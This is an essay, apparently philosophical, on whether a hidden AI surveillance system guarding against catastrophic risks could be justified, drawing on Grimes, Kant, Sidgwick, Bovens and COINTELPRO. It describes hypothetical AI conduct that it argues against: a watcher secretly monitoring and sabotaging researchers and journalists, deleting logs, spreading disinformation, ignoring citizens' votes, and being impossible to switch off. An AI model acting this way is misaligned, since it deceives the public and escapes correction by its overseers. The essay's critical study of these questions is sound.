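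A government that discovered the secret policing would probably conclude that a foreign power had attacked it. It might retaliate against the wrong country, and it would certainly start replacing its equipment. Secret policing of individuals could therefore cause the sort of conflict between states that Bostrom classes as a Type-2a danger.

### Watching the people who might find it

Security researchers, network engineers, data-centre auditors and investigative journalists would be among the people most likely to discover a hidden watcher. To stay secret, the watcher would have to monitor them even though none of them was planning to destroy a city, and interfere if they got too close, perhaps by deleting a log file or damaging a journalist's reputation.

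This goes beyond anything that Bostrom's argument supports, since hardly anyone condemns looking for spyware on one's own computer. An open watcher could leave such people alone, because they would have nothing to discover except its methods. Secrecy would thus add a whole class of innocent targets, and these are the people from whom the public would normally learn that someone was abusing power. (How anyone could oversee such an agency is a further problem.)

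The number of people to monitor might also grow. As other AI systems get better at finding flaws in software, more non-experts can search for hidden code. The watcher would have to stay ahead of all these systems, or tamper with them so they don't detect it.

### How long insiders keep quiet

People often dismiss large conspiracies on the ground that somebody would have talked. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this intuition into a formula. He assumes that every insider has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing the secret in any given year, whether deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough. For *N* insiders:

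Expected leaks per year: *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Chance of exposure within *t* years = 1 − e^(−*φt*)

The chance that the secret has come out reaches 50% when *t* = 0.693 ÷ *φ*. With 1,000 insiders and a *p* of 4.09 in a million, *φ* is about 0.0041, so this takes about 170 years.

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals. PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme, ran for about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it, and the agency had 30,000 staff. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis for about 25 years, and Grimes counted 6,700 possible insiders. The FBI's use of unsound forensic tests was exposed six years after the first known warnings, and he counted 500 staff. He assumed each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave leak rates of 4.09, 4.20 and 245 in a million per person per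 year, and he used the lowest to be generous to conspirators.

| Insiders | Even odds of exposure at 4.09 in a million | At 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.1 years | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 170 years | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 1,700 years | 29 years |
| 10 | 17,000 years | 280 years |

Grimes soon had to publish a *Correction* (2016). His original formula works only if the number of insiders stays constant. For a group that shrinks as members die, it implied that the chance of the secret having come out would rise for some decades and then fall, which is impossible because a secret cannot be restored once it is exposed. The corrected version adds up the risk year by year. The figures in the table are unaffected because they assume a constant number of insiders. mjrobbins (2016), a reader commenting on the journal's website, objected that Grimes could not have tested the model on a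 broad enough range of cases if a major mathematical error made no difference to the conclusions.

The leak rate is a more serious weakness. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes had only three cases, which differ greatly and all came to light. Nobody can count the secrets that have never come out, so the sample may make people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. The Tuskegee researchers had published their results in medical journals, which makes the study an odd example of a secret.

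Counting an agency's whole staff as insiders causes the opposite error. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees had known about PRISM, the same six years would imply a leak rate a hundred times higher, about 409 in a million. At that rate, 1,000 insiders would have even odds of exposure after two years instead of 170. Grimes may therefore have put the rate too high by studying only failures, or too low by overcounting insiders, and three cases are not enough to tell which error is larger. The formula shows how much the number of insiders matters, but its 170-year figure is not a reliable forecast.

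An AI could keep the number of people who know the secret very small. A conventional agency monitoring the whole world would need hundreds of thousands of people, and on almost any estimate one of them would soon talk. If software did the monitoring and arranged the interceptions, perhaps ten people would need to know. Even at the highest of Grimes's three rates, ten insiders would have only about an 11 per cent chance of exposing the secret in fifty years.

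A leak would be even less likely if the conspirators never had to recruit anyone. Ryan Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that no argument from leaks can rule out a small conspiracy that needs no new members. Suppose ten founders start a system that then runs itself, and each lives for another forty years. Together they have 400 person-years in which to talk. Under the corrected formula, the chance that at least one of them does is between 0.2 and 9 per cent, depending on the leak rate used.

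People can also work for a secret project without knowing its real purpose. In Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man*, a fictional story by Tegmark, a small team inside a technology company builds a powerful AI called Prometheus. The AI makes films, which the team sells through a media company that claims to buy them from studios in remote places. The team hires real screenwriters as a front, and its data centre staff believe they are running an ordinary cloud-computing business. As the business grows, outsiders begin to suspect that a powerful AI is behind it, and the team responds with disinformation. Real intelligence agencies also routinely divide up work in this way.

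Grimes's model leaves out discovery by outsiders, which would probably be the greater danger to a watcher with ten insiders. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* describes how the public learned of COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign to discredit political activists. The Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI stole files from one of the bureau's offices and gave them to the press. An AI would have no paper files to steal, but it would need chips, electricity and network connections, and somebody may eventually ask what they are for.

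However, a leak might not expose the watcher. Hagen observes that several people have made apparent confessions about the assassination of President Kennedy without settling anything. An insider who announced that an invisible AI was preventing disasters would sound like the many people who already believe such things without evidence, and the watcher might do best to ignore him. Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they achieve their purpose. That would not help a hidden watcher, whose work would continue as long as the dangerous technology existed.

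### What people do when they think someone is watching

One argument for concealment is that people who don't know they are under surveillance won't change their behaviour because of it. Bostrom himself warns that people who believe everything they say is on the record may become guarded and conventional.

The best-known evidence comes from Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. In *Chilling Effects*, Jon Penney studied how often people read English Wikipedia articles on subjects that might worry someone who feared surveillance. He chose the articles from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He compared the level and trend of monthly views before and after the disclosures, from January 2012 to August 2014.

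Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the institute where Penney was a fellow, reports that traffic to encyclopaedia articles on terrorist groups and their methods dropped by nearly 30 per cent. The drop was larger for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* gives a simpler comparison of average monthly views before and after June 2013, which shows a fall of 526,614, or about 19.5 per cent. These readers had apparently stopped reading articles they were legally entitled to read.

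The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that a comparison group of articles about US security forces lost far fewer readers than articles about terrorism. This suggests that the drop was not simply due to fading public interest in terrorism or readers moving to other sites. Other research has found smaller effects. A study of Google searches found that searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent. Sören Preibusch, who examined Bing searches and use of the privacy browser Tor, found that people changed their behaviour but that the change "faded quickly". The disclosures seem to have made some people more cautious, though the size and duration of the effect are uncertain.

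PRISM had been running for about six years when it was exposed in 2013. Penney's study compares Wikipedia reading before and after people learned about the surveillance, so its baseline comes from a period when the monitoring was already under way but unnoticed. Secrecy had apparently kept the surveillance from deterring readers until then.

Spying by the Stasi, the East German secret police, did longer-lasting damage. Some regions had many more informers than others for administrative reasons. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020) compared places on either side of the borders between these regions, which were otherwise likely to be similar, and used a further statistical technique to separate the effect of spying from other local differences. It found that where there had been more informers, people in reunified Germany trusted one another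 and institutions less, had lower incomes, and were more likely to be unemployed and less likely to be self-employed. An earlier version of the study (2016) also found less social activity, and more people moving away throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

The Stasi's informer network was a shallow secret. East Germans knew that informers existed but not which of their friends and colleagues were among them, so they had good reason to stop confiding in anyone. A hidden AI would not need informers and might do less harm to friendships. The Stasi also ruined careers and imprisoned people, and many Germans later read their own files, so the study can't separate the effects of suspicion, persecution and discovery. It does suggest that surveillance can reduce trust in a society long after the surveillance ends.

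Hiding the watcher would avoid these harms only if the secret lasted, and would otherwise postpone them. The delay could be valuable, because generations might live and die without feeling watched. But people could react worse to discovering a hidden system than they would to an open one. They would learn that an AI had been reading their messages and that somebody had deceived them about it for decades. They would also wonder whether the watcher had caused past lost parcels, failed experiments and unexplained car crashes.

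Suspicion alone could do some of this damage. If rumours spread but nobody could prove them, the deep secret would become a shallow one, and people would censor themselves. Unlike the inmates of Bentham's prison, who know the rules, they would have to guess what was forbidden, and cautious people would probably avoid far more than they needed to.

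## Whether a policy that must stay hidden can be justified

Suppose a secret policing program ran for decades and nobody ever found out. Most of the people it monitored would never notice any harm, but they might still have a complaint, because somebody had decided how to police them and made sure they could not object. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known argument for this view in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795).

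### Kant's test

Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general policy on which someone acts, is incompatible with publicity. The test is whether the policy could still achieve its purpose if it were announced. In one of Kant's examples, a large state wants to annex a small one whose land breaks up its territory. If the large state announced a policy of taking over small neighbours whenever this suited it, the small states would band together and rival powers might intervene. The policy works only if nobody knows about it, and Kant took this as a sign that it is unjust.

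The same reasoning gives an argument against a hidden watcher:

1. A policy that would fail if declared wrongs the people it affects.
2. Hidden policing would fail if declared.
3. Hidden policing therefore wrongs the people it affects.

The second premise is a prediction about how people would react, although it sounds true by definition because nobody can openly run a secret system. The policing is meant to prevent devastation, and announcing it would not necessarily defeat that purpose. An announcement would deter some attackers, but it would also put careful plotters on their guard and might prompt voters to demand an end to the monitoring. Freedom tags could survive an announcement, but a watcher that relied on people's own phones might not. The premise is plausible for the kind of hidden watcher that somebody could actually build.

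A very powerful watcher may also have no need for secrecy. An AI that nobody could switch off could announce itself and carry on as before. Kant accepted a similar result for rulers: one with irresistible power can openly threaten rebels with death because the announcement does him no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that the stronger a despot is, the more of his policies will pass Kant's publicity test. Kant's partial answer was that failing the test shows a policy to be wrong, but passing it does not show that the policy is right. Even so, it would be strange if a watcher could stop failing the test merely by gaining more power over people, so there must be more wrong with such a policy than that it would collapse if people knew about it.

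### Undercover police

Ordinary police work is a problem for the first premise. An officer who infiltrates a gang of arms dealers cannot tell them who he is, and the police cannot announce the date of a raid on the mafia, because everyone they wanted to arrest would hide. Both plans would fail if declared, yet hardly anyone thinks they wrong the criminals. A test that condemned them would condemn much policing that nearly everyone accepts.

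In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), a chapter on Kant's test, the legal philosopher David Luban suggests that a policy's failure when made public is a sign of injustice only if the people who would make it fail have, at least in part, good moral reasons for doing so. This distinguishes the small states in Kant's example, which have a good reason to defend their independence, from the gangsters, who have no good reason to escape the police.

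One way to tell which case secret policing resembles is to ask what would happen if everyone except people planning to destroy a city were told about it. If the policing still worked as well, keeping it secret would be like keeping quiet about the date of a raid. If it failed because ordinary people refused to accept it, the secrecy had been a way to get around their refusal, for which they could have respectable reasons, including privacy and the fear of turnkey totalitarianism. In practice both groups would react to an announcement, so the secrecy would serve both purposes, and the people running the system could always claim that it was aimed only at the plotters.

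A British case shows how the two can mix. In 1968 London's Metropolitan Police set up the Special Demonstration Squad, whose officers lived among political activists for years under false names. Some took the identities of dead children, and several had sexual relationships with women who did not know they were police. The squad closed in 2008, and most of this came out only after 2010. In 2023 the official inquiry into undercover policing examined the squad's early years and concluded that it would have come to a rapid end if the public had known its methods at the time. The inquiry was very nearly applying Kant's test to a real police unit, with the actual British public in place of Kant's ideally rational one. People can know that the police infiltrate gangs of arms dealers and still support it, but they would not have supported what this squad did.

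### Public rules about secrets

The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposes a way to keep Kant's idea and still allow the arms-dealer operation. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) quotes his view that the conflict over secrecy "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself". Citizens need information to hold a government to account, but they may also want it to do things it can only do in secret. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* describes Thompson's solution as "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The public decides openly which kinds of thing officials may hide, and officials then keep particular secrets under that rule.

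Undercover work passes this version of the test because Parliament can debate when the police may use false identities, and the only secret is which gang member is the officer. The shallow secrets of a freedom-tag system pass too, because people who know a secret exists can argue about whether it should be kept.

The rule can even cover a refusal to say whether a secret exists. American agencies sometimes answer a freedom-of-information request by neither confirming nor denying that they have the documents. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s in a secret attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The response reveals almost nothing, but anyone can read the law that permits it, and a court can review whether an agency used it properly.

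Whether such a rule could justify secret surveillance depends on how generally the policy is worded. Luban noticed that a very specific policy nearly always fails Kant's test and a very vague one nearly always passes.

| The policy as stated | Could a government declare it? |
|---|---|
| Officials may do whatever best protects the public. | Yes, but it would permit almost anything. |
| An agency may secretly monitor everyone to prevent mass killing, and will never confirm that it is doing so. | Yes, but everyone would then know that a watcher might exist. |
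| An AI reads nearly everyone's messages and sabotages suspects, and the public must never learn that such a thing is possible. | No. |

Kant's text does not settle which wording to use, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious unsolved problem with the test. A sensible minimum is that people should be able to work out from the declared policy roughly what officials might do to them. Only the second wording meets this standard, but using it means the secret is no longer deep.

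A deep secret is hard to justify because its keepers cannot defend even the general policy to the people it affects without giving away part of what they are hiding. Pozen calls it a paradox that the best justification for keeping a deep secret is that nobody can justify it to others. He adds that the keepers have little basis for believing that the public would agree with them. To find out, they would have to consult more people or reveal more, which would make the secret shallower. An official who sincerely believes that everyone would want the policy if they understood it is therefore relying on a guess, and by keeping the secret deep he prevents himself from checking it.

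Pozen also describes a harm that occurs even if nobody objects. People who are unaware of a deep secret mistake its deliberate effects for chance. If a watcher sabotaged a chemist's harmless experiments, she would conclude that she was bad at chemistry and might rearrange her life around that belief.

### Rawls and Bentham

The political philosopher John Rawls made publicity part of his account of justice. He held that everyone should know the basic rules of their society and know that everyone else knows them. This excludes principles that work only if some people remain ignorant of them. People must also be able to find out what the rules require of them and tell, at least roughly, whether others are complying.

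The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three arguments for this condition. First, people who do not know the rules they live under cannot freely accept them. Second, they cannot see themselves as upholding fair arrangements with their fellow citizens. Third, institutions last longer when people can see that they are just. A hidden watcher would do badly on the first two counts, however well it behaved. On the third, it might last a long time, because people cannot withdraw support from something they have never heard of, but it would last only as long as the secret did.

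Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a society, and a single undercover operation does not violate them. A permanent system that monitored everyone on Earth and decided whom to stop would be much harder to treat as an operational detail. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that the demands of justice can be too vague to verify. In wartime Britain, for example, people felt bound to "do their bit" although nobody could say exactly how much that was. His example is a good reason to relax Rawls's demand for precision, but it doesn't help justify a secret system, because the British all knew they were expected to contribute.

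Jeremy Bentham's case for open government is more practical. In his *Essay on Political Tactics* he argued that officials behave better when the public can see what they do, that people trust a government they can observe, and that an open government learns from outsiders. A secret surveillance program would lose that last benefit. If it treated a common solvent as a sign of bomb-making, thousands of chemists could easily correct the error, but none would know about it.

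Bentham called secrecy an instrument of conspiracy and said it ought not to be the system of a regular government. He still allowed exceptions, such as when publicity would help an enemy, and he favoured secret ballots where open voting would expose voters to pressure. As a utilitarian, he judged rules by their effects on people's happiness, so he could not rule out in advance that secrecy might sometimes do more good than harm.

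### Acts that are right only if secret

Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that "secrecy may render an action right which would not otherwise be so". He reasoned that an act affects people directly and also influences what others do once they hear of it. A particular lie might spare someone great pain and do no other harm, so it would be right if nobody heard of it. But if everyone learned that such lies were acceptable, the lie would be wrong, because people would lie more often, misjudge when a lie was justified and stop trusting one another.

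Sidgwick saw that this applies to his own doctrine. If people learned that secrecy can make an act right, they would use the idea as an excuse, so he thought it best to keep that opinion comparatively secret too. He nevertheless published it. Philosophers call such a view esoteric morality. In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) defines a moral theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it or rely on it.

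In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick's view that some acts are right only if virtually nobody will learn of them. They regard this view, known as esoteric morality, as an implication of consequentialism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best results. They think it also helps explain why people's disapproval of what consequentialism implies need not be a reason to reject the theory. Disapproving of secret exceptions to moral rules is a useful habit because most people who make them are wrong to do so, but this does not show that every exception is wrong.

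A follower of Sidgwick could make a strong case for a hidden watcher. Suppose that over a century an open watcher would leave a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that killed 1.2 billion people, and a hidden one would leave a 5 per cent chance. (The percentages are invented.) Hiding the watcher would then save 60 million lives on average. Being deceived is bad for people, but most of them would surely rather be deceived than dead, and so would their children. On this view, following Kant's test would mean letting millions of people die so that the survivors could know the truth about their police. The case for secrecy would be stronger still if news of one careful watcher would lead a dozen governments to build careless ones.

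The argument's weak point is its assumption that hiding the system would save those lives. A hidden system gives up deterrence and compulsory tags, so it might leave more risk than an open one. Pozen argues that a utilitarian defence of deep secrecy must also assume that people decide better without outside criticism and that they are pursuing the right goals. Sidgwick's own examples are of limited help because they concern acts that do no harm while they stay rare, such as an occasional lie, whereas a hidden system would deceive everybody for as long as it existed.

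His doctrine would also make public assurances worthless as evidence, because someone who accepted it might sincerely believe that he ought to condemn secret surveillance in every speech while building a system for it in private.

### Government House

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a colonial governor. In this picture, an enlightened few run other people's lives by a theory they do not trust those people to understand. Luban thinks Sidgwick's wish to hide the doctrine itself goes further, and calls the result conspiratorial utilitarianism.

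The name is unflattering, but it doesn't refute Sidgwick's view. Colonial governors mostly served their own countries, and a defender of Sidgwick can say their rule was wrong for that reason. Luban argues more specifically that people who say the public is too foolish to be told the truth have to show that leaders are less foolish. Leaders reach office by election, inheritance, ambition or luck, none of which reliably selects wise people.

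An AI watcher might meet that challenge better than any governor, since it could know more than the public about pathogens and explosives. But knowing the facts does not settle how much privacy a given reduction in risk is worth. Pozen makes this point with the example of an American public health agency that secretly delays news of a new virus to avoid a panic. Its staff's expertise in viruses does not make them experts on how to weigh a panic against people's chance to protect themselves.

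Cholbi develops a similar thought into a general objection to esoteric morality. Each person has special insight into how good or bad things are for her. A theory that must stay hidden from some people therefore cannot be shown to distribute benefits and burdens fairly, because those people never get to say what the burdens are like. A watcher might treat the chemist's ruined career as a small loss for the sake of safety without ever learning what the career meant to her.

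Brad Hooker, whom de Lazari-Radek and Singer also criticised, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He is a consequentialist as well, but he judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if nearly everybody accepted them. He holds that moral rules must be suitable for teaching openly and for justifying one's conduct to others. If everyone learned the rule "Monitor people secretly whenever you are confident that this will save many lives", every confident government would build a secret monitoring system and every citizen would suspect that one existed. By Hooker's standard it is a bad rule, even if a single system built by a careful group would have done some good.

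De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that the careful group isn't proposing to teach its rule to anyone, so it hardly matters what would happen if everyone learned it. Hooker thinks that being able to justify an act to others is part of acting morally, while on Sidgwick's view it is a habit that usually does good. This disagreement is no longer about effects, and no experiment could settle it. But people who are unsure which view is right have a reason to be wary of an act that only one of the views permits, especially when the people who want to do it also estimate its benefits.

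### Hiding a recipe

"Easy nukes" is the hardest case for anyone who believes in publicity. If President Roosevelt had explained a ban on nuclear physics, he would have told the whole world how to make the weapon, just as Szilard risked telling each colleague he warned. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information. If Roosevelt had refused to explain, the government would have closed university departments and forced out their staff for reasons that nobody could examine.

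An American court faced a real version of this dilemma in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland, who thought that secrecy shielded the nuclear establishment from scrutiny, had worked out the bomb's basic design from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March, fearing that a mistaken ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In September a Wisconsin newspaper published an amateur researcher's letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article in November.

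No public evidence shows that either publication helped anyone build a bomb. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so the magazine's readers could not have made one. The case therefore supports Morland's complaint that officials can exaggerate a danger when outsiders cannot check their claims. If the article had described a weapon that anyone could make at home, publishing it would have been monstrous, even though Morland would still have been right that secrecy has drawbacks.

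The case also shows how much can stay public when a recipe is kept secret. Congress had passed the secrecy law openly, and newspapers reported the lawsuit and argued over who was right. The magazine's lawyers could read the secret evidence once they had security clearances, but they could not discuss it with their clients. The process was awkward and partly unfair, but nobody had to hide the existence of the law, the court or the Department of Energy.

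An information hazard is thus a strong reason to hide a recipe, but justifying a hidden institution takes a further premise. One candidate is that people could infer the recipe from the institution. This is a real worry about a ban on nuclear physics, because physicists could infer from the ban where to look. The worry is much weaker for a system that watched for every kind of mass killing, since it would not point to any particular field. If states built the system before anyone had drawn a black ball, in line with the argument for early preparation, there would not yet be a recipe to infer. Later, the list of suspicious activities could reveal a great deal, so the operators would have to keep that list secret.

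Whether plotters could escape any system they knew about depends on the equipment, and Bostrom designed the freedom tag to work on people who know they are wearing one. If only a hidden system could stop the attackers, that would be a serious reason for secrecy, but its defenders would have to show that surprise mattered more than the deterrence and compulsory tags that secrecy rules out.

The remaining possible reason for secrecy is that the public would abolish the system if it knew. This supports secrecy only if the public would be wrong to do so, the people running the system know that, and being right entitles them to overrule everyone else. The possibility that someone could make a nuclear weapon from glass and batteries doesn't support any of these three claims.

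Governments tend to skip these steps and just say that secrecy was necessary. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska examines the idea behind such claims, that citizens' right to hold a government to account gives way once a danger passes some threshold. She objects that each new danger is a reason to lower the threshold, until it no longer limits anything. For example, the British government can block the release of documents in "exceptional" cases. After ministers refused to release the minutes of Cabinet discussions about the Iraq war, the Information Commissioner worried that requests for such minutes would always count as exceptional. Mokrosinska concludes that necessity can't give a state the authority to act in secret, even if people are later glad that it did.

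Her objection still matters even though the death of 1.2 billion people would pass any reasonable threshold. Officials decide whether a danger is that large, and if the whole system is a deep secret, no outsider can notice when they lower the threshold from the destruction of a civilisation to the destruction of a city, and then to a riot.

Her own example of deep secrecy for the sake of survival is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its defenders say it protected democracy itself. The project stayed hidden for about three years. Six days after the destruction of Hiroshima, the government released the Smyth Report, which described the project's history, organisation and basic physics but left out how to build a bomb.

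### Voting for it in advance

If the objection is that nobody agreed to the secrecy, perhaps people could agree beforehand by voting on whether to permit a surveillance program whose existence no official would ever confirm. Thompson explains that the vote would have to come first and be general, because asking people to approve a particular secret reveals it. He compares this problem to the uncertainty principle in physics. Pozen describes the usual democratic solution in three stages: people decide what kinds of secrets to allow, officials keep some, and the public judges the results later.

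Duncan MacIntosh makes the fullest case for advance authorisation in *Logically Private Laws* (2018). He considers laws that must stay secret to exist and do good, because if they were public, wrongdoers would evade them and squeamish citizens would repeal them. He compares such citizens to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged for release. By disobeying him later, they did what he really wanted. MacIntosh argues that citizens who want security above all, and who know they will lose their nerve when they see what it involves, can likewise authorise their leaders to act without telling them.

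The comparison with Ulysses has some force, since people do make sensible decisions in calm moments and regret them under pressure. But Ulysses knew about the ropes, had chosen them for himself and expected his crew to untie him once the danger had passed. Voters who approved surveillance that was never confirmed would not learn when the danger was over, and they would lose the chance to change their minds for good reasons. MacIntosh treats a later wish to repeal the laws mainly as weakness of will. Yet people often learn something about a policy by seeing it in action, and a voter who watches surveillance ruin an innocent neighbour may be better informed than she was when she voted for it.

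MacIntosh answers part of this objection. He says that secret laws have a half-life, because threats fade and people's considered views change, and that leaders have a duty to review them. He also expects elected representatives and judges to know about the laws and supervise them. These secrets are therefore shallower than the secret of a hidden watcher known to ten people. His evidence that people have consented to such laws is weak. Americans never voted for secret laws after the September 2001 attacks, and he infers their consent from their acceptance of a constitution that arguably lets the president do whatever defence requires. He admits he is unsure how sweeping an authorisation can be and still express people's will.

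An explicit vote would be much better evidence of consent. For the vote to count as consent, voters would have to know roughly whom the watcher could monitor, which acts it could prevent and what it could do to suspects. Everybody would then know that a watcher might exist, so the secret would already be shallow. The vote could authorise officials never to confirm the watcher's existence, much as in a Glomar response, but it could not authorise a deep secret.

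The vote would also have to include everyone the watcher might affect. A majority of Americans cannot consent on behalf of Brazilians, and a global vote would still leave out people not yet born. Of the people alive fifty years after a worldwide vote of adults, only about a fifth would have been old enough to take part. Later generations could vote again every ten years, but they would not know whether the watcher existed, whom it had stopped or how often it had been wrong.

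## Who could correct a watcher nobody knows about

Any system that monitors billions of people will sometimes make mistakes. If a publicly known system mistook a chemist for a bomb-maker, she could complain, a court could demand an explanation, and a legislature could change the rules. Somebody would have to discover that a secret system existed before any of this could happen.

### The parts of accountability

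Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor might be an official or an agency, and the forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The relationship has three parts:

1. **Disclosure.** The actor has to tell the forum what he did, and explain himself if something went wrong.
2. **Answering.** The forum can question him about whether the information is adequate and whether he acted properly.
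3. **Consequences.** The forum passes judgement, and the actor may suffer for it, through a fine, a veto, dismissal or public disgrace.

Bovens's definition of accountability requires only that consequences be possible. Without that possibility, the actor is just volunteering information. Openness isn't enough either, because a government can publish its records without anyone in particular having to examine them. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability includes establishing who caused what and building the means to punish misconduct.

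This definition doesn't require the forum to be public, and Bovens counts an official's superior as one. The ten or so people who might run a hidden watcher could therefore hold it accountable in a narrow sense, if it reported to them honestly and they could switch it off. But nobody could hold those people accountable, and the billions under surveillance could not even ask for disclosure.

Bovens finds three main reasons in the literature for wanting accountability. It lets citizens control the people who govern them, it prevents concentrations of power, and it makes governments learn from their mistakes. Ten conscientious insiders could help a hidden watcher learn from its mistakes, but they could not give citizens control over it.

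### Bostrom's safeguards

Bostrom suggests several safeguards for an open system. Each requires certain people to know that the system exists.

| Safeguard | Who has to know |
|---|---|
| AI and human overseers watch the freedom officers for abuse | The overseers, and somebody outside to whom they can report |
| Several independent parties must consent before the system operates | Those parties, and whoever appoints them |
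| Decision-makers see only the data they legitimately need | The engineers, and anyone who checks their work |
| A random panel of 100 citizens votes on suspicious recordings | Eventually, almost everybody |

Limits on data would survive secrecy best. Software can blur faces without the public knowing about it, but outsiders could not check that it does. The consent rule would survive in a weaker form. Engineers could split a cryptographic key among five people so that the watcher ran only if all five agreed. But no parliament or court could appoint them, so the founders would choose them and probably their successors too. The five would also have to rely on the watcher for most of what they knew about its work.

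The citizens' panel appears only in a note, as a way to crowd-source some of the monitoring. When the AI flags something, it sends an anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen people, who have a duty to watch it and vote. If at least 10 per cent think it deserves investigation, the authorities receive the recording with the identities restored.

The panel would protect people against officials with a grudge, but less well against popular prejudice. If 5 per cent of the public would find a recording alarming, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that ten or more panellists will. If 20 per cent would, the panel will almost always pass it on. The police would therefore probably make regular visits to a man whose prayers alarmed one viewer in five.

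Panels would also take up a lot of people's time. Reviewing the 8.3 million false alerts a day estimated earlier would require 830 million viewings a day, or one for every ten people on Earth. If panels saw only the 83,000 cases a day that officers wanted to investigate, the average person would serve about once every 2.7 years, which is much more practical.

A hidden watcher could hardly use such panels. Even if it consulted them on only 8,300 genuine plots a year, it would let 830,000 people into the secret annually. At the lowest of Grimes's leak rates, one year's panellists would produce about three leaks a year. The watcher could instead disguise the recordings as routine video-labelling work, so that the viewers didn't know what their votes were for. Their answers might improve its judgement, but they would not restrain it, because it could ignore a vote without anyone knowing the vote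 had taken place.

Nielsen asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning a system that suppresses catastrophic risks while keeping people at least as free as they are today. (By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, not necessarily mathematical proofs.) He notes that most surveillance systems have had little external oversight, have rarely divided the work among people with different motives, and have often faced no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because designers have not yet tried some obvious improvements. A hidden watcher could divide its work among several AI systems, but it could not have external oversight.

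### The 99 per cent limit

Bostrom limits the policing to acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, and he mentions a figure of more than 99 per cent of the population. He adds that the majority should also hold among "power-weighted domestic stakeholders", meaning people counted according to their influence.

This limit would be strict if applied honestly. One per cent of the world's population is 83 million people, so the police could not act against a strike, a protest or a heresy with that many defenders. Under an open system, a legislature could publish a list of forbidden acts, and defence lawyers could argue about what the list covered. Families would also notice if the police started arresting tax protesters.

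Nobody outside could compare a hidden watcher's actions with such a list. The watcher might know public opinion better than any pollster, since it would read nearly everyone's messages. But people can condemn an act without wanting anyone to prevent it secretly. Nearly everyone strongly condemns beating a child, but far fewer would accept an AI listening in every home to stop it. The watcher would have to decide which of these attitudes counted. It would already have gone past the limit if it interfered with people who came close to finding it.

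Vague categories make such limits easy to stretch. In 1940 the US Attorney General, Robert Jackson, warned that there were "no definite standards" for what counted as subversive, as there were for murder or larceny. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) quotes his warning and describes what happened when officials ignored it. The FBI investigated the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, for more than 25 years over possible Communist connections, although a report in the first year had found that it tended to avoid Communists. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide who had tried in 1970 to loosen the limits on domestic spying, told the committee that officials could move from targeting "the kid with a bomb" to targeting one with a picket sign, and then one with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

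### COINTELPRO

COINTELPRO, the campaign the FBI began against political activists in 1956, is a useful comparison because it involved secret interference as well as spying. The Church Committee found that intelligence agencies had anonymously tried to break up marriages, damage careers and provoke rivalries between groups that might end in deaths. It noted that victims of earlier abuses, such as the wartime detention of Japanese Americans, at least knew what the government was doing and could challenge it in court, whereas targets of a covert operation might never suspect that the government had caused their misfortunes.

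The first disclosure came from burglars who took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971. One of the documents carried the unexplained heading "COINTELPRO". Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC, asked what it meant, which he could not have done without knowing the term. He sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained records after an 18-month court battle.

Official supervisors had done much less. The Church Committee found that presidents and attorneys general had given the FBI broad orders without defining limits, and had been reluctant to learn the details. In 1972 the Attorney General said he did not know whether the FBI had guidelines for domestic intelligence. The Justice Department opened no investigation of COINTELPRO until 1974, three years after it became public, and then agreed to work from summaries the FBI had prepared. Many illegal or abusive operations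 ended only after Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to.

Throughout, FBI superiors supervised their agents closely, programmes went through a well-defined approval process, and staff put virtually everything in writing. So internal review can be thorough and still approve abuses if the reviewers share the aims of the people they review. The written records did help later, because the committee could read them.

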